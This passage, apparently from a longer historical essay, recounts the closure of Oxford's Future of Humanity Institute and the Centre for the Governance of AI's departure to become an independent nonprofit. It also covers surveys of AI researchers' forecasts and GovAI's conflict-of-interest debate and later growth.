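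GPI also produced more of the kind of work the faculty respected. Its researchers published in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and Ough calls the institute less zany than FHI and "more academically legible". However, GPI also had different leaders, so we cannot determine from this comparison whether leadership or publication habits mattered more.

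The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) announced that it had closed at the end of July 2025, 15 months after FHI, and gave no reason. Its closure may have had nothing to do with the faculty, so it is little evidence of why FHI failed.

### The university's explanation

In a brief public statement, the university said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It also recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field". According to Bostrom, the university told him that it did not have the operational capacity to manage FHI and, when he asked, that the 1996 email had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

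Sandberg gives this explanation some support, since he blames the unspent part of the 2018 award partly on the faculty's limited capacity. An institute of 40 people on short contracts, many of them from other disciplines, creates a lot of work for a philosophy faculty's office. If the faculty could not keep up, it might well have stopped new hiring without meaning any harm.

Lack of capacity is a less convincing reason for closing FHI altogether. By 2024 the institute was much smaller than in 2020, so it should have been easier to manage. Ough also found that within four months of the closure Oxford announced a group in the Faculty of Philosophy called the Human-Centered AI Lab, which promised "big-picture thinking" about the future of AI. If the faculty had room for a new group on a similar subject, it probably objected to running FHI in particular.

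Whatever the university told Bostrom, the email could have influenced the closure, because the faculty decided not to renew the contracts only months after the investigation ended. But the university was considering FHI's future before the email came out. One commenter in *FHI has shut down yesterday* had by then advised a review of FHI's position within Oxford, and described the relationship as "already highly dysfunctional".

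### Attempts to save FHI

At some point FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge the vice-chancellor, who runs the university, to give FHI more autonomy. This was reasonable, since the freeze also affected Open Philanthropy by keeping FHI from spending much of the 2018 award.

The appeal was also risky because it meant using a donor to go over the faculty's head. FHI staff told Ough that it was not well received. It does not seem to have helped, since FHI remained under the faculty's control and the freeze continued. It is harder to judge whether it did any damage, because the university has never described its reaction and relations were already bad.

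FHI's senior staff considered other ways out. They discussed appointing a chief executive and leaving Bostrom in charge of research, which would have answered much of Cotton-Barratt's criticism. They also discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university, but were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford. They held talks with the Faculty of Physics about a transfer. When that failed too, some of them suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging it, although Ough reports no evidence of this.

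### What it cost the operations staff

A few administrators did most of the paperwork that Bostrom kept away from his researchers. He recalled that Singh had worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks, and Flynn, who was there, wrote that this was no exaggeration. University salary rules also kept junior administrators' pay very low.

Flynn believed that the operations staff had kept FHI alive long enough for its ideas to spread to dozens of other organisations, and he was grateful to them. But he wrote that the work later had "terrible consequences" for their physical and mental health, their families and sometimes their careers, and he did not want anyone else to make the same choice.

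Ó hÉigeartaigh was more critical. He wrote that FHI had praised people for working absurd hours when it should have been fixing "a clearly dysfunctional situation", and that this was one of his reasons for leaving. He thought there may have been too much anger on both sides to put things right by the time of the freeze, but that FHI certainly could have done so while he was there. The administrators' efforts may even have delayed a solution by hiding the problem from their colleagues. Bostrom said that FHI's researchers had probably never fully appreciated what went on behind the scenes.

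## Why the Centre for the Governance of AI left the university in 2021

FHI lost its largest team, GovAI, soon after the freeze began. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, started the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale in 2016. He came to FHI in 2017 and set up the Governance of AI Program, and GovAI succeeded both groups in 2018. GovAI gives 2018 as its founding date on its website, while Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group who now runs GovAI, counts from 2016.

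### What GovAI studied

FHI researchers were interested in the politics of AI before Dafoe arrived. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of several teams racing to build advanced AI, in which each team can go faster by taking less care. According to Sandberg's summary of the result, teams may choose speed over caution when the winner takes everything.

In his 2018 research agenda, Dafoe turned worries like this into a plan for a field. The agenda has three parts. The technical landscape covers how fast AI might advance and what it needs to do so. AI politics covers what companies, governments and the public are likely to do about it. Ideal governance covers which institutions we would want if we could choose them.

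Much of the work that followed was about politics. Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report on China's AI capabilities corrected several common misconceptions about the country's competition with the United States. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. They concluded that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but some of that support may be cynical and may not last. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to share any extraordinary profits.

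One early project dealt with nearer-term dangers. In February 2017, FHI held a workshop in Oxford with experts on AI, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. A report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), came out a year later with 26 authors, including seven at FHI and three at OpenAI. It considered only deliberate harm, and only AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years.

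Brundage and colleagues mainly argued that AI could reduce the work an attack takes. An attacker usually has to choose between reaching many victims and deceiving each one well. Spear phishing, for example, uses fraudulent messages that somebody has to research and write for each recipient. If AI does that work, attackers no longer have to choose, and more people can attack more targets more often. The researchers also expected new kinds of attack, such as impersonating people with synthetic speech or directing a swarm of thousands of tiny drones. In politics, they worried about automated surveillance and propaganda, most of all in authoritarian states.

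*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* made four fairly mild recommendations, which mostly asked researchers, policymakers and security experts to work together and take misuse seriously. It also suggested, as a topic for further study, that researchers in some areas should assess a paper's risks before publishing it, which was more controversial in a field that published almost everything. It did not settle whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run. That caution looks sensible, since GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes increasingly notable uses of AI by both.

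### The survey of AI researchers

GovAI's staff also worked on the survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite on the risk from AI. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied in May and June 2016. Katja Grace worked at FHI and at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and Dafoe was one of her four co-authors.

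The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and her co-authors fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run outcome would be "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction) and a 20% chance that it would be extremely good.

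The invitation did not mention the subject, which made it less likely that only people with strong views would reply. The bigger problem is that the answers depended heavily on the wording. When the survey instead asked some respondents when machines could do every occupation, logically a very similar question, they gave a 50% chance of this within 122 years. Answers also varied by region. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. Forecasts for automating their own job, AI research, ranged from 80 to 124 years by region. GovAI now plans to study the effects of automating AI research in 2026.

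For some years, the date by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance hardly changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) put it at 2060, based on a survey in late 2019, and *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) put it at 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a survey of 2,778 researchers from six conferences and journals, held in October 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and put the date at 2047. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

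The typical estimate of the danger changed much less than the date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the figures for one of the 2023 questions, about human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. The median among 1,321 respondents was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher numbers. In the paper's own survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard, the mean answer to a similar question was 50.5% before the event. People who choose to hear about AI risk are a poor guide to what AI researchers think, which is why it matters that the original survey contacted everyone on a list.

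Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* the results were still to come in October 2025.

### Two accounts of the exit

According to GovAI's 2021 EA Forum post *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the move began when Dafoe was offered a senior role at DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The university told GovAI that he could not hold both that role and his Oxford post, and that GovAI could not remain an Oxford research centre unless he did. GovAI chose to become an independent nonprofit.

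Sandberg does not mention DeepMind in this connection. He writes that GovAI left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" that the faculty's administration had imposed.

These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. In the same post, GovAI explained that it had already considered the benefits of a nonprofit, particularly "much lower administrative overhead" and the chance to do more. It added that most of its members were at other universities, companies and think tanks, so it had less need of an Oxford affiliation than FHI's philosophers did. Its report on 2021 is even closer to Sandberg's account. GovAI named greater flexibility in hiring and fundraising as a particularly significant result of leaving, and the faculty had frozen both.

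The freeze also helps explain why GovAI did not simply look for another director. Replacing Dafoe would have required a senior appointment in a faculty that had stopped FHI from hiring. By Sandberg's account, the faculty had made senior appointments from outside philosophy nearly impossible even before the freeze. GovAI did not mention the freeze in its announcement, but it had reason to be tactful, because several of the people it wanted to involve still worked at FHI and needed the university's approval to take part.

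Whether GovAI would have left without the DeepMind offer remains in dispute. The 2021 post is the better evidence on what set off the move, because GovAI's own staff wrote it at the time, whereas Sandberg was writing three years later about the faculty that had just closed his institute. But the post is vague on how far the earlier plans had gone. GovAI had considered a nonprofit to support people working on AI governance, which could have existed alongside an Oxford centre. Judging from the dates, I think the offer determined when GovAI left and the restrictions made leaving attractive.

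 The question had a limited life in any case, since GovAI could not have stayed at FHI beyond April 2024.

### The conflict of interest

Dafoe was going to co-lead the new organisation while working at DeepMind. A commenter, Ofer, immediately objected in the comments on GovAI's announcement. AI regulation can affect the share price of Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, so Ofer saw a severe conflict of interest in anything GovAI did, or chose not to do, about regulation. Ofer later withdrew a claim that Alphabet has a duty to maximise its share price, but maintained the main objection.

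GovAI replied that its policy work had seldom taken a view on whether there should be more or less regulation. It had not yet settled its rules, but it expected to have a board on which no one sector (industry, policy or academia) held a majority. It also expected anyone with a clear conflict of interest to withdraw from the decision, for instance if GovAI were ranking AI companies by how responsible they were. After the relaunch, GovAI published a conflict-of-interest policy in which it said it did not currently accept money from private companies. Ofer welcomed this but wanted a rule against taking such money in future, because even the hope of a grant can influence people.

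Recusal works when there is a decision to withdraw from, such as whether to publish a ranking, but it does little about projects that nobody proposes because they would embarrass the director's employer. Ofer had asked about that problem. The rule on company money also did not address the original objection, which was about Dafoe's salary, not GovAI's grants.

A change in Dafoe's role did more. By the relaunch he was president, an advisory position, and Garfinkel led GovAI as acting director. Dafoe still sat on the five-member advisory board, as did Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who were then outside directors of OpenAI, but he is not on the present board. GovAI has also become more willing to criticise companies and recommend regulation. In 2025 some of its researchers raised concerns about AI companies that allow themselves weaker safeguards when a competitor releases a risky model, and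 others proposed a new British regulator for advanced AI. This cannot show what GovAI chose not to study in 2021, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that GovAI protects the industry.

### The relaunch and what FHI lost

GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit but stayed in Trajan House. It planned to keep its research, seminars and fellowships and to add a conference and prizes.

GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021. It thanked Open Philanthropy, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and a donor that gave through an organisation called Effective Giving. When Ofer asked about this last donor, GovAI answered that the donor was a nonprofit with money from outside the AI industry and wished to remain anonymous, so outsiders could not check this description.

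CEA provided what GovAI called "enormously helpful operational support" and acted as its fiscal sponsor, meaning that CEA's legal charity received GovAI's money and gave it a legal home. The arrangement was meant to be temporary, but GovAI describes 2025 as its first full year as an independent organisation, so it seems to have relied on a sponsor until some time in 2024. GovAI had left the faculty for a charity that was also funded by FHI's main funder and was under a statutory inquiry from December 2022.

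When GovAI relaunched, Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI and headed its remaining AI governance team. But the work was now centred at GovAI, and FHI could not hire people to rebuild it. Even Ord, who stayed at FHI, published his 2022 study of the atomic bomb's lessons through GovAI. FHI had spun off projects before and regarded this as a success, but in earlier years it could start new ones to replace them.

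### GovAI in 2026

GovAI finished 2025 with 40 full-time staff, about as many as FHI had at its peak, and six more were due to join in January 2026. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, nearly twice as much as the year before. Leaving Oxford made this growth possible, but part of the growth came from governments and donors becoming far more interested in AI after 2022.

In April 2025 GovAI moved its main office from Oxford to King's Cross in London, and it is setting up another office in Washington. Garfinkel is executive director, and Markus Anderljung, who helped manage the exit, directs policy and research. The board still has strong links to the old Oxford circle. Its members include Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once managed FHI's relations with the faculty. Open Philanthropy still funds GovAI.

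Training is now a large part of GovAI's work. In 2025 it received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships and hosted at least 74 fellows. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. GovAI also advises governments and AI companies, and Anderljung helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a vice-chair.

The research has become more concrete since Dafoe's agenda. One team estimates how much specific AI abilities would increase specific risks. Luca Righetti, for example, asked what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a science degree to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%, or 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with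 strong records reviewed the work and reached similar median figures, though all were very uncertain.
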